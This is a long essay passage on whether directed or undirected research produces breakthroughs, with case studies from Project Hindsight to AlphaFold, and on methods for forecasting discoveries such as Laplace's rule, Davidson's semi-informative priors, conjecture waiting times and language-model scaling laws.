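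The investigators drew a historical chart for each innovation and sorted the events into research without a mission, research for a mission, and development. About 70% were research without a mission, which the investigators defined by its motive, the search for understanding "without special regard for its application". This research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The chart for ferrites, ceramic magnets used in early computer memories, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, runs through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in the early 1950s.

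| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 weapons and other military systems | Five new products, instruments and techniques |
| What the investigators traced | Only what was new since the previous system | The whole background of the innovation |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Main way of sorting events | Type of work | Motive for the work |
| Main result | 91% technology, 9% science | About 70% research without a mission |

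### Why the two studies disagree

The time window is the usual explanation, and clearly part of the answer. Bullpup went into development in 1954, only nine years after Hindsight's cut-off. By Hindsight's figures, directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Much of the undirected work behind these systems was therefore too old to count. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepted this, and warned that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from the project about the long-term value of undirected research.

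The timing figures in TRACES allow a rough check on how much the window matters. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the events without a mission had already happened, compared with 38% of the events with one. Suppose TRACES had ignored everything older than that. Out of every 100 events, 70 had no mission, and about 21 of those would remain. If the other 30 all followed the pattern for mission research, about 19 of them would remain. The share without a mission would then fall from 70% to roughly 53%, still far above two events in 710.

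The choice of cases probably explains much of the rest. Hindsight looked at improvements to existing types of weapon and subtracted everything the predecessor already contained. If a new torpedo relied on the same physics as an old one, that physics was not counted. TRACES looked at things that had not existed before, so it had nothing to subtract. The categories also differ, since Hindsight's 9% describes a type of work and the 70% in TRACES describes a motive, which each TRACES team judged for itself without very detailed rules. Hindsight looks less extreme when its events are sorted by motive, because 39% of them were not aimed at a specific system's requirements, although many of those surely had some practical purpose.

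Stanley and Lehman could accept both results. A better torpedo is usually a modest objective, and they agree that modest objectives can be achieved by pursuing them directly. A new kind of product is more likely to need a step that nobody planned. This interpretation seems broadly right, but the studies support it only weakly, because both started with successes and traced them backwards. Hindsight had no control group of failures, and TRACES picked five innovations that had worked. Neither counted the undirected research that led to nothing, and a funder choosing between directed and undirected research would need that count most.

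Tracing backwards also has no natural end. Every weapon in Hindsight relied on Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, so anyone who looks back far enough will find undirected research behind any of them. And a count gives the transistor the same weight as a minor improvement to a fuse.

Chait, Lyons and colleagues used the method again between 2004 and 2006 to trace the critical technology events behind the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. Since they also studied weapons, their work doesn't show what the method would find for a civilian invention.

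### Papers that wander from their grants

A study that starts from the funding and follows it forwards avoids part of this problem. Medical research suits such a study because people have argued for decades about whether money for one disease helps with others. In 1946 the first head of the grants programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote that the bypaths of research often lead to more important findings than the main roads. Patient groups that lobby for research on their own disease assume that research aimed directly at it is more likely to help.

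Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, matched 90,962 NIH grants from 2008 to 2016 to the resulting papers, which gave about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. The NIH assigns disease and research-area categories to its grants but not to the papers, so the researchers trained a program on the grant abstracts to assign the same categories to the papers. They called a category "unexpected" if the paper had it and the grant did not.

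In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one unexpected category. The researchers adjusted for near-duplicate categories, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", and for the program's mistakes.

| | Papers with at least one unexpected category | Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 70% | 40% |
| After allowing for the program's errors | 66% | 35% |
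| After grouping similar categories | 58% | 33% |
| After both adjustments | 55% | 30% |

Only 13% of papers had no category in common with their grant, or 11% after grouping. So most papers differed a little from their grant in subject, but few were on a different subject altogether. Aslan and colleagues reasonably say that both sides of the old argument can find support in these results.

About 13% of the grants came from calls in which the NIH had set money aside for a narrowly defined area. Papers from these grants were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to have an unexpected category, after the researchers allowed for factors such as the grant's size and the number of categories it started with. This is the opposite of what we would expect if aiming suppressed unexpected results. The main type of grant for projects that scientists propose themselves was also about 6 percentage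 points less likely than other types to produce an unexpected category. However, grants focused on a disease had a slightly lower share of unexpected categories, as defenders of basic research would predict.

These differences are small, and Aslan and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. The NIH may, for example, issue special calls in areas where work already crosses boundaries. But the study provides no evidence that targeting a medical grant keeps its results within the targeted area.

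A paper can also change category without being close to a breakthrough. Suppose a diabetes grant leads to a paper on kidney damage in diabetic patients. The paper gets a kidney category that the grant lacked, even if the scientists always meant to measure kidney function and used a standard test. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that results classed as unexpected may not have surprised the investigators. Conversely, a diabetes grant could produce a completely new idea about diabetes without adding a category. Restricting the sample to the most cited papers hardly changed the results, but citations are only a rough sign of importance. The study measures how far research departs from its label, and most of those departures are probably ordinary.

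### Projects that aimed at a goal and reached it

Any general case against objectives also has to account for projects that set an objective and achieved it. William Duggan, who teaches strategy at Columbia Business School, makes a similar case, arguing that successful people watch for opportunities with large payoffs at low cost and set their goals only afterwards. Econlib (2007) asks whether the Moon landing and the Manhattan Project are counter-examples to his thesis.

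The Manhattan Project and the Moon landing fit Duggan's argument better than one might expect. The Manhattan Project began in 1942, more than three years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. President Kennedy announced the Moon landing as a national goal in May 1961, three months after George Low's working group had told NASA's leadership that a landing needed no breakthrough. Missile work had already produced many of the stepping stones. For instance, the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance system for the Polaris missile before it designed Apollo's. Its missile engineers weren't trying to reach the Moon, but their work resembled part of what a landing needed, and NASA could easily see the resemblance.

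People often draw a much larger lesson from Apollo. According to *Book Review*, by the economist Kay (2021), Mariana Mazzucato's *Mission Economy* argues that governments could deal with problems like dementia and climate change by adopting its methods. That may work for problems where somebody could write a list like NASA's, with known tests for the open questions. Parts of climate policy look like this, since engineers already know how to build wind turbines and power lines. Nobody can be confident of having such a list for dementia, and Apollo's management methods would not supply one.

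The Human Genome Project also had a known route to its goal. Frederick Sanger had published a practical method for reading DNA in 1977. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a 15-year project at $200 million a year, and advised mapping the genome and improving the technology before sequencing on a large scale. The project started in 1990. Its leaders could track the cost of reading each letter of DNA, and lowering that cost brought the goal closer. They declared the sequence complete in 2003, two years early. However, about 8% of the genome remained unread until 2022, when newer machines could read long repetitive stretches.

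Even so, the project relied on a discovery from unrelated research. Its mapping work used a technique for copying DNA that depends on an enzyme from a bacterium microbiologists had found in the 1960s while studying life in Yellowstone's hot springs. A sensible genome planner would not have funded that research, but by 1990 there was no need to, because companies were already selling the enzyme. The project's supporters also promised a revolution in medicine, a far more ambitious goal than the sequence. Progress towards it has been slower and much harder to measure.

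Of these cases, AlphaFold fits Stanley and Lehman's argument least well. DeepMind built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for about 50 years. Since 1994, researchers had tested their methods in a contest held every two years, predicting structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. For roughly a decade, scores on the hardest proteins barely improved. AlphaFold's first version won in 2018. The second had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in 2020, and researchers consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

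DeepMind had a fixed objective and a numerical score, and it reached the objective in about four years, but it drew on work by people with other aims. Crystallographers had been depositing protein structures in a public archive since 1971, and they had determined them mostly to study those particular proteins. Cheap sequencing, partly a legacy of the genome project, had produced huge numbers of related protein sequences, which helped because amino acids that change together across species are often close together in the folded protein. The second version of its system also relied heavily on attention, a technique popularized by machine translation that lets a network weigh how much each part of its input matters to each other part.

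Nobody could have written out those steps in 1994. By 2016 most of them existed, but probably nobody could have shown that they were sufficient, and the team found out by trying. After winning in 2018, the team replaced most of its design. A program that only accepts small improvements to its best candidate would not have done that. In this case, people with a clear target looked for stepping stones in other fields and used the score to check whether they worked.

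The argument would be circular if every directed success counted as modest because it succeeded, since no success could then count against it. Apollo and the genome project avoid this problem because expert groups wrote down their plans beforehand. AlphaFold doesn't have an equally clear document. Its goal may be best described as ambitious for decades and then modest from shortly before or during DeepMind's attempt, but that description wouldn't have been much help to someone deciding in 2016 whether to pursue it.

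### Where language models came from

The history of today's language models partly supports each side. The graphics chips came from video games. The text came mostly from people writing web pages and books for one another. In 1951 Claude Shannon studied how well people could guess the next letter of a passage, to measure the information in printed English. Speech-recognition engineers later used word prediction to choose between words that sound alike. Researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. A planner in 1990 who ranked research projects by how much they resembled general intelligence would probably have put most of this work near the bottom.

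The decisive experiments at OpenAI also began as something of a sideline. In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that a single unit inside it tracked whether a review was favourable, though nobody had trained it to do so. Radford's first GPT model followed in 2018. At the time, games looked like a more direct route to general intelligence than product reviews. OpenAI was better known for a program that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that could turn a block, and its rival DeepMind was famous for playing Go.

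OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 to build general AI, and DeepMind's founders had started with the same aim in 2010. That objective seems to have mattered a great deal once the first models worked. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2 had a year earlier, and its design was largely the same. OpenAI paid for a model of that size because it believed that scale would lead to something important. Probably few people would have spent that much on computing just because the results were interesting. Google had invented the transformer and was using it in translation and search, where even a modest improvement was useful, so it had less reason to make such a bet.

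This is hard to reconcile with the claim that making a great achievement an objective makes it less likely. Work on translation and search might have led to the same models a few years later without these laboratories, and nobody can rerun the 2010s to check. The laboratories had a very distant goal, but at least in their early years they didn't make every project justify itself by its closeness to general AI. They left researchers like Radford fairly free to try things, and moved most of their money only after one of those things had begun to work. The national AI programmes of the 1980s had nearly as grand goals, but they committed to particular machines and methods much earlier.

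## What can be predicted about a discovery nobody has made

There are several ways to estimate when somebody will make a discovery of a certain kind, though the estimates tend to span a very wide range. Its content is much harder to predict, since a missing step can come from work on product reviews or from a bacterium in a hot spring. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre both argued that future discoveries are unpredictable as a matter of logic. They were largely right about the content of a discovery, but their argument doesn't rule out estimating its timing.

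### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Popper made the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his word for the view that history follows patterns from which people can predict its course, and his main target was Marxism. The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
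3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's preface, where he claimed to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". Mises Wire identifies the key step as the second premise, that we cannot predict the growth of scientific knowledge, and this seems right. Popper argued that people cannot know today what they will only find out tomorrow. If a physicist could work out next year's theory now, the discovery would happen now rather than next year.

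MacIntyre gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first person has to describe a rim, a hub and spokes, and in doing so invents the wheel, which leaves nothing to predict.

This argument works only if the prediction has to describe the wheel in full. The first speaker could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones within ten years. That is a real prediction because it could turn out false, and it doesn't describe how to make a wheel.

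The wheel is also unusual because describing it is most of the work of inventing it. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev noticed a gap in his periodic table and predicted an element with an atomic weight of about 72. Clemens Winkler discovered that element, germanium, in 1886, and its weight is within one unit of the prediction. Mathematicians regularly do something similar when they make conjectures, which state exactly what they expect somebody to prove. The second premise is therefore false if it means that nobody can predict anything about future knowledge, but true, and close to a tautology, if it means that nobody can state all of a discovery before making it.

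The first premise is hard to dispute, but how much it matters depends on what is being forecast. A demographer can estimate how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 20 years without knowing what physicists will discover by then. Popper agreed that his argument ruled out only predictions of social developments that new knowledge might influence.

For an ambitious objective, the argument means that nobody can write the missing step into a roadmap. At most, a planner can describe what the step would have to do. The planner may still be able to estimate when the step will arrive without knowing what it is, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

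### Experts who thought a discovery was far away

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, thinks experts are poor judges of when a breakthrough will come. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the scientists who go on to build them. He thinks this happens because experts say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and being unable to see how feels the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. He expects outsiders to do even worse, because the date depends on what the best-informed group knows.

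His examples are Wilbur Wright, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Rutherford, and they don't all hold up equally well.

In a 1908 speech in France, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew in 1903. He was recalling the forecast seven years later, and in another account he remembered saying that it would not happen in their lifetime, so the number fifty is a little doubtful. In the summer of 1901, the brothers' new glider had produced much less lift than they expected from the published tables. That autumn, a few months after Wilbur's forecast, they built a small, inexpensive wind tunnel that let them measure what they needed to know. They tested many wing shapes in it, and their 1902 glider flew well.

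Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. According to Leo Szilard, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" early that year, soon after news of fission reached America. When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. That is equivalent to Yudkowsky's 90%, but it sounds much less dogmatic. Things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and Fermi was soon running experiments to find out whether a chain reaction was possible. He oversaw the first self-sustaining one in December 1942. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years away, but he admits that he has no citation, so the remark is best not used as evidence.

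When Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in a 1933 speech, he was talking about breaking up atoms by firing particles at them, which took far more energy than it released. He was right about that method, but wrong to extend the point to anyone who hoped to get power from atoms. Yudkowsky says Rutherford was dismissing net energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until 1938. Szilard later said that a newspaper report of the speech had set him thinking about a chain reaction.

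These corrections make the experts look less foolish. Wright and Rutherford were judging the methods they had, and how hard a problem is with today's methods is weak evidence of how hard it would be with methods nobody has thought of.

A good forecast can look foolish if it is made just before the event. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls, even immediately before the roll that comes up 1. Suppose that 100 discoveries each have a 2% chance of being made in any given year, so that they take 50 years on average. Experts who say "fifty years" about all of them are right, but around four of the discoveries will arrive within two years, and people will tell stories about those four.

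It is also easy to find examples of the opposite mistake, expecting a breakthrough too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, no country had approved one.

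Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also called flight decades away when it really was, and he argues that such statements carry little information either way. That may be true, but his three cases can't establish it, because he picked them for how soon the discovery came. A proper test would collect forecasts, including dull ones, before anyone knew the outcome, then check how often "decades away" was followed by a short wait and how often by a long one.

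### Laplace's rule

A forecaster who distrusts expert impressions can start with the record of failure alone. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the eighteenth century. Assume that every year has the same chance of success, p, but that nobody knows p, and treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year works out at 1/(n+2). For the chance of another m years without success, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

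(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Nearly everything cancels. The chance of success within m years is one minus this, or m/(n+m+1).

Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, so at the start of 2026 it had been open for 166 years. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/168 (about 0.6%) for a proof within one year and 10/177 (about 5.6%) for a proof within ten. A mathematician working with AI proved it in November 2026.

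That success doesn't refute Laplace's rule, just as rolling a 1 doesn't refute the odds on a die. The rule uses only the length of the wait, so its estimate is always lowest right before the wait ends. *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (Trefethen, 2026) dates Fermat's Last Theorem to 1637 and its proof to 1994, and the Poincaré conjecture to 1904 and its proof to 2002. Just before those proofs, the rule would have put the chance of a proof in the coming year at about 0.3% for Fermat's Last Theorem and 1% for the Poincaré conjecture.

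The rule is much worse at the beginning of a project. With n = 0, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone applying it just after the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power would have estimated a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950.

The answer can also depend on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who counts in decades gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while one who counts in years gets 10/21. Sevilla and Erdil remove the problem by dividing time into smaller and smaller intervals. After T years without success, the chance of success within t more years becomes t/(T+t), which is 1/2 for the earthquake.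 For the Riemann hypothesis it is 1/167, so the correction makes almost no difference when the record is long.

### Starting from a better guess

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to correct Laplace's rule for making early success too likely. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. With research dated from 1956, Laplace's rule gave a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Much of that 20% comes from the assumption that the founders of the field had an even chance of achieving AGI in their first year.

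Davidson's method has four inputs:

- the chance of success in the first trial;
- the date when serious attempts began;
- what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year, a certain amount of research work or an increase in computing power;
- how firmly to hold the first guess as failures accumulate.

If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N and the last input keeps Laplace's value, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is m/(N+n+m−1). Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson preferred N = 300, which lowers that chance to about 4%.

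He chose 300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to achieve. He listed 11 cases in which a scientific field explicitly set out to build or discover something and succeeded, after a median of 75 years. He also looked at how rarely a technology transforms work and society, and at how long mathematical conjectures stay open. He called all these arguments fairly weak. The result is sensitive to the number chosen, since a first-year chance of 1/100 gives a 9% chance of AGI by 2036 and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%.

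The definition of a trial matters nearly as much. His central estimate rose to 8% when he measured trials by research work and to 15% when he measured them by computing power, because both were growing quickly, so more trials fitted into each year. After combining the versions, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Perhaps his most useful finding is that a record of failure barely changes the forecast of someone who already expected a long wait. With N = 300, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who argues that AGI must be far off because researchers have been failing since the 1950s is mostly relying on a prior belief that it was extremely hard.

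A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objects that the "first trial" of something like AGI has no clear meaning, and calls the framework useless. Davidson replies to this sort of criticism that the inputs affect the answer much more than the picture of separate trials does. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it makes the answer depend on guesses about the inputs. He also deliberately ignored everything known about how capable AI systems were. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only about research effort and the absence of AGI. The 8% was a starting point that leaves out evidence available to anyone who has used a recent AI system.

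### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has some of the best data on waiting times, because it is usually fairly clear when a conjecture was posed and when it was solved. In 2010 *New Scientist* published an estimate, based on the waiting times for 18 solved problems, of roughly a 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) Readers objected that the sample left out problems that were still open.

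Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 were solved and 84 were open. A constant 1% chance of being solved each year fitted the data about as well as anything else, which means an average wait of 100 years. They estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024.

That number looks too high even if their model is right. Stephen Cook posed P versus NP in 1971, and the number matches the chance of solving a problem within 53 years if the chance is 1% each year. But P versus NP was still unsolved in 2012, so only the next twelve years count, and the chance of solving it in that time is about 11%. It was still open at the end of 2024.

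Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, did a similar exercise for AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. Her method also accounts for how long open conjectures have lasted so far. The data fitted a curve on which half of the conjectures are resolved within 117 years, a rate of about 0.6% a year. Davidson's figure of 1/170 for conjectures comes from this work.

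Laplace's rule and Bergal's curve both give 0.6% for the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but the agreement is mostly a coincidence. Under Laplace's rule, the yearly chance falls the longer a problem stays open, while on Bergal's curve it stays the same. For a 20-year-old conjecture, Laplace's rule gives 4.5% for the next year, more than seven times the curve's figure.

Neither dataset is a fair sample of open questions. Conjectures often become famous because nobody has solved them for decades, and ones solved within a few years may never have had a Wikipedia entry. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list is missing many of these. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. The 0.6% is best read as a rough figure for famous problems.

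The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023, *Measure is unceasing*) avoided some of this by fixing his list before testing Laplace's rule. He collected 206 open conjectures and calculated how many should be solved if the rule is right. The 90% range was 6 to 16 within three years and 11 to 24 within five. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *"All conjectures" is a pretty natural reference class*, points out that solutions are correlated, since whatever speeds up work on one conjecture probably helps with others. The test is therefore closer to one observation than to 206. Its five-year window ends in January 2028, so it includes the first years in which AI systems solved well-known open problems. A count above 24 would be unsurprising and would be weak evidence of how the rule performs in quieter periods.

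### When the search changes

All these estimates treat one year much like another. In Laplace's rule, 1926 and 2026 each count as a single attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, although 2026 had far more mathematicians with much better tools. Hisano and Sornette concluded that this problem undermined their own result, because growth in the number of mathematicians essentially hides the true distribution of waiting times.

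In 2026 the search changed much faster than the number of mathematicians ever had. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics papers from March 1 to August 20 of that year. The share of papers reporting a substantive contribution from AI, such as part of a proof, rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. These papers contained 717 entries for named open problems, of which 510, or 71%, were described as fully resolved. The 71% is not a success rate, because people seldom write papers about problems on which they made no progress. Still, the older waiting times arose under very different conditions. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

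One possible fix is to count effort instead of years. If the work on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 equaled ten ordinary years of work, then m is 10 and the chance of a proof that year rises from 0.6% to 5.6%. If it equaled a hundred ordinary years, the chance is 100/267, or about 37%. The right multiplier can't be determined from the record since 1859, so forecasters have to estimate it another way, for instance by measuring how often the new methods succeed on other problems.

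Two studies from the autumn of 2026 did roughly this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI models on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none, so each solution from the best model cost about $10,000 on average. More attempts suggested that a larger budget would produce more solutions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its odds of solving each problem on a list of open problems in geometric analysis before trying to solve them. It solved 9 of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open.

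A success rate per attempt is more useful than a rate per year when the number of attempts is changing quickly, but it applies only to similar problems and similar models. The geometric analysis study excluded famous flagship problems, so its 10% rate is little help in forecasting a proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who had tested only the four weaker models on the Erdős problems would have recorded no successes.

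### Several unknown steps in a row

So far we have treated success as a single event, but an ambitious objective may need several unknown steps, and people may be unable to look for the second until they have found the first. Suppose a goal needs k such steps in sequence, and researchers find each one at a constant rate of r per year. The average remaining wait for each step is 1/r years, however long people have already been looking for it. The whole goal takes k/r years on average, with a standard deviation of √k/r years.

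With r = 0.5, the waiting times are as follows:

| Unknown steps remaining | Average wait in years | 90% range in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 to 6.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.7 to 9.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.7 to 15.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 8.0 to 26.3 |
| 1, 4 or 7, equally likely | 8 | 0.3 to 19.7 |

With one step left, the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom. With four steps left, it is less than six times the bottom, because quick and slow steps partly cancel out. If a forecaster knew k and r, a goal with many missing steps would be further off, but the uncertainty about its date would be smaller relative to the wait.

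Usually nobody knows k, and Popper's argument helps explain why: it is hard to count steps without knowing something about what they are. In the last row of the table, which shows the effect on a forecast, the average wait is still 8 years, as with exactly four steps, but the range is much wider at both ends. The variance of the total wait is the average of k plus the variance of k, all divided by r². For exactly four steps that is 4/0.25, or 16, so the standard deviation is 4 years. When k could be 1, 4 or 7, its variance is 6, and the variance of the total wait becomes 10/0.25, or 40. The standard deviation rises to 6.3 years, and more than half the variance comes from not knowing how many steps there are.

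In this model, the chance of success can rise after years of failure, whereas under Laplace's rule it falls with every failed year. With four steps, the chance of finishing in the first year is 0.2%, but if eight years pass without the final result, the chance for the ninth year is 21%, because researchers have probably found some of the steps by then. For the forecaster who started with equal odds on one, four and seven steps, the chance in the ninth year is only 12%, because the long wait has also raised the probability of seven steps from one in three to about two in three.

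Davidson also tried sequential models, and in his versions the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After about 50 years, their estimates were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model. He had assumed nothing about how many steps were already complete, so there could always be only one left.

A forecaster who could recognize each step toward a discovery as it happened would do better, and could take two years off the average wait each time. Some steps are easier to recognize than others. Physicists understood within weeks what fission might lead to, but when Lee de Forest patented his vacuum tube in 1908, nobody had reason to count it as a step toward the electronic computer.

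The steps may not have to come in sequence, either. If researchers can look for all four at once, and find each at the same rate as before, the average wait falls from 8 years to about 4.2. A mathematical proof is often closer to the sequential case, because an idea may make sense only after an earlier one. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), which discusses an OpenAI model's solution to a problem Erdős posed in 1946, describes proofs by the sequence of hints a solver would need. It says that AI might not yet manage proofs that need many hints, but that people find those very difficult too, and it bets against a plateau.

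The rate of 0.5 was only an example. If researchers work twice as fast, every figure in the table halves, so an error in r matters as much as an error in k. The natural way to estimate r is from how quickly the field found its earlier steps, but a field that found three steps in six years may have found the easy ones first.

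## Measured trends as a sign that a goal is within reach

A planner who can't list the remaining steps towards a goal may still have a chart of past progress. The chart is strong evidence that the goal is modest if it meets three conditions:

1. The measured quantity has improved smoothly over a wide range.
2. The causes of the improvement can continue.
3. The goal is a point on the same scale.

The Human Genome Project, with its falling cost per letter of DNA, met these conditions fairly well. Shieber's spring-makers also had a rising trend, but a spring can store only a limited amount of energy, and no jump is high enough to count as flying.

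### Scaling laws

AI research has an unusually clean trend of this kind. When developers train a language model, they track its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to the computing power, data or parameters used in training. For computing power, it usually has this form:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the computing power. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can always guess the next word of a text. The other term, A·C^(−a), is the reducible error. Researchers estimate E, A and a by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to the results.

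Suppose a is 0.05, roughly the value that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 using a version of the formula without E. Ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a drop of about 11%. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage. If E is 1.9 and the reducible error is 1.0, the total falls from 2.9 to about 2.79, or about 4%.

The exponent makes an enormous difference to the cost of further progress:

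| Exponent a | Fall in reducible error from ten times the computing power | Computing power needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times as much |
| 0.093 | 19% | 1,700 times as much |
| 0.154 | 30% | 90 times as much |

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the exponent of 0.093 on small models. They compare it with 0.154 from a 2022 DeepMind study, which used different data and split text into pieces differently. The exponent can therefore differ between setups, so a planner has to measure it for the method in use.

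Once developers have measured a trend, their forecasts can be very good. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A lower loss is a modest objective for anyone who can pay for the computing and find enough text, but hardly anyone wants one for its own sake.

### Why skills are harder to predict

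The second-largest version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right. The largest, with about 13 times as many parameters, got about 80% right. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples of what they called "emergent abilities", which small models lack, large models have, and nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small models' results. If they were right, even a perfect forecast of the loss would give little warning of what the next model could do.

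Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring creates much of the suddenness. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
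|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A score that gives partial credit can rise steadily while one that counts only fully correct answers stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement at arithmetic looked gradual. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

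This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter to users, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all. It is therefore better to forecast the gradual quantity and then convert it to the measure users care about. For GPT-4, OpenAI extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate on a set of programming problems, and its predictions were mostly close. But the conversion requires knowing the steps, or at least having a test that can detect partial progress, and no one could have measured partial progress toward the idea of the vacuum tube.

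The results are mixed even for ordinary tests. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2025), predicted a larger model's error on the correct answers, then converted that into a score. They used small models that took 1% as much computing power as the target models. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but off by about 7 points on average on four others. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), re-examined published results and found that only 39% of tasks followed a simple, predictable trend, and that small changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

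Schaeffer and another group of colleagues found one reason for this in multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on the probability it gives the right answer compared with the probabilities it gives a few particular wrong ones. As models get larger, the probability of the right answer rises fairly regularly, but the probabilities of the wrong answers fluctuate, and a forecaster has to predict those too.

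Forecasters can also ignore computing power and extend the trend in skills over time. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares eight kinds of curve for doing this. The group fitted each curve to the scores available up to a certain date, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This is a much fairer test than drawing a curve through all the points afterwards. On three of the four measures, several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so the group couldn't determine the exact growth rate from the data.

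### The same two scores on different scales

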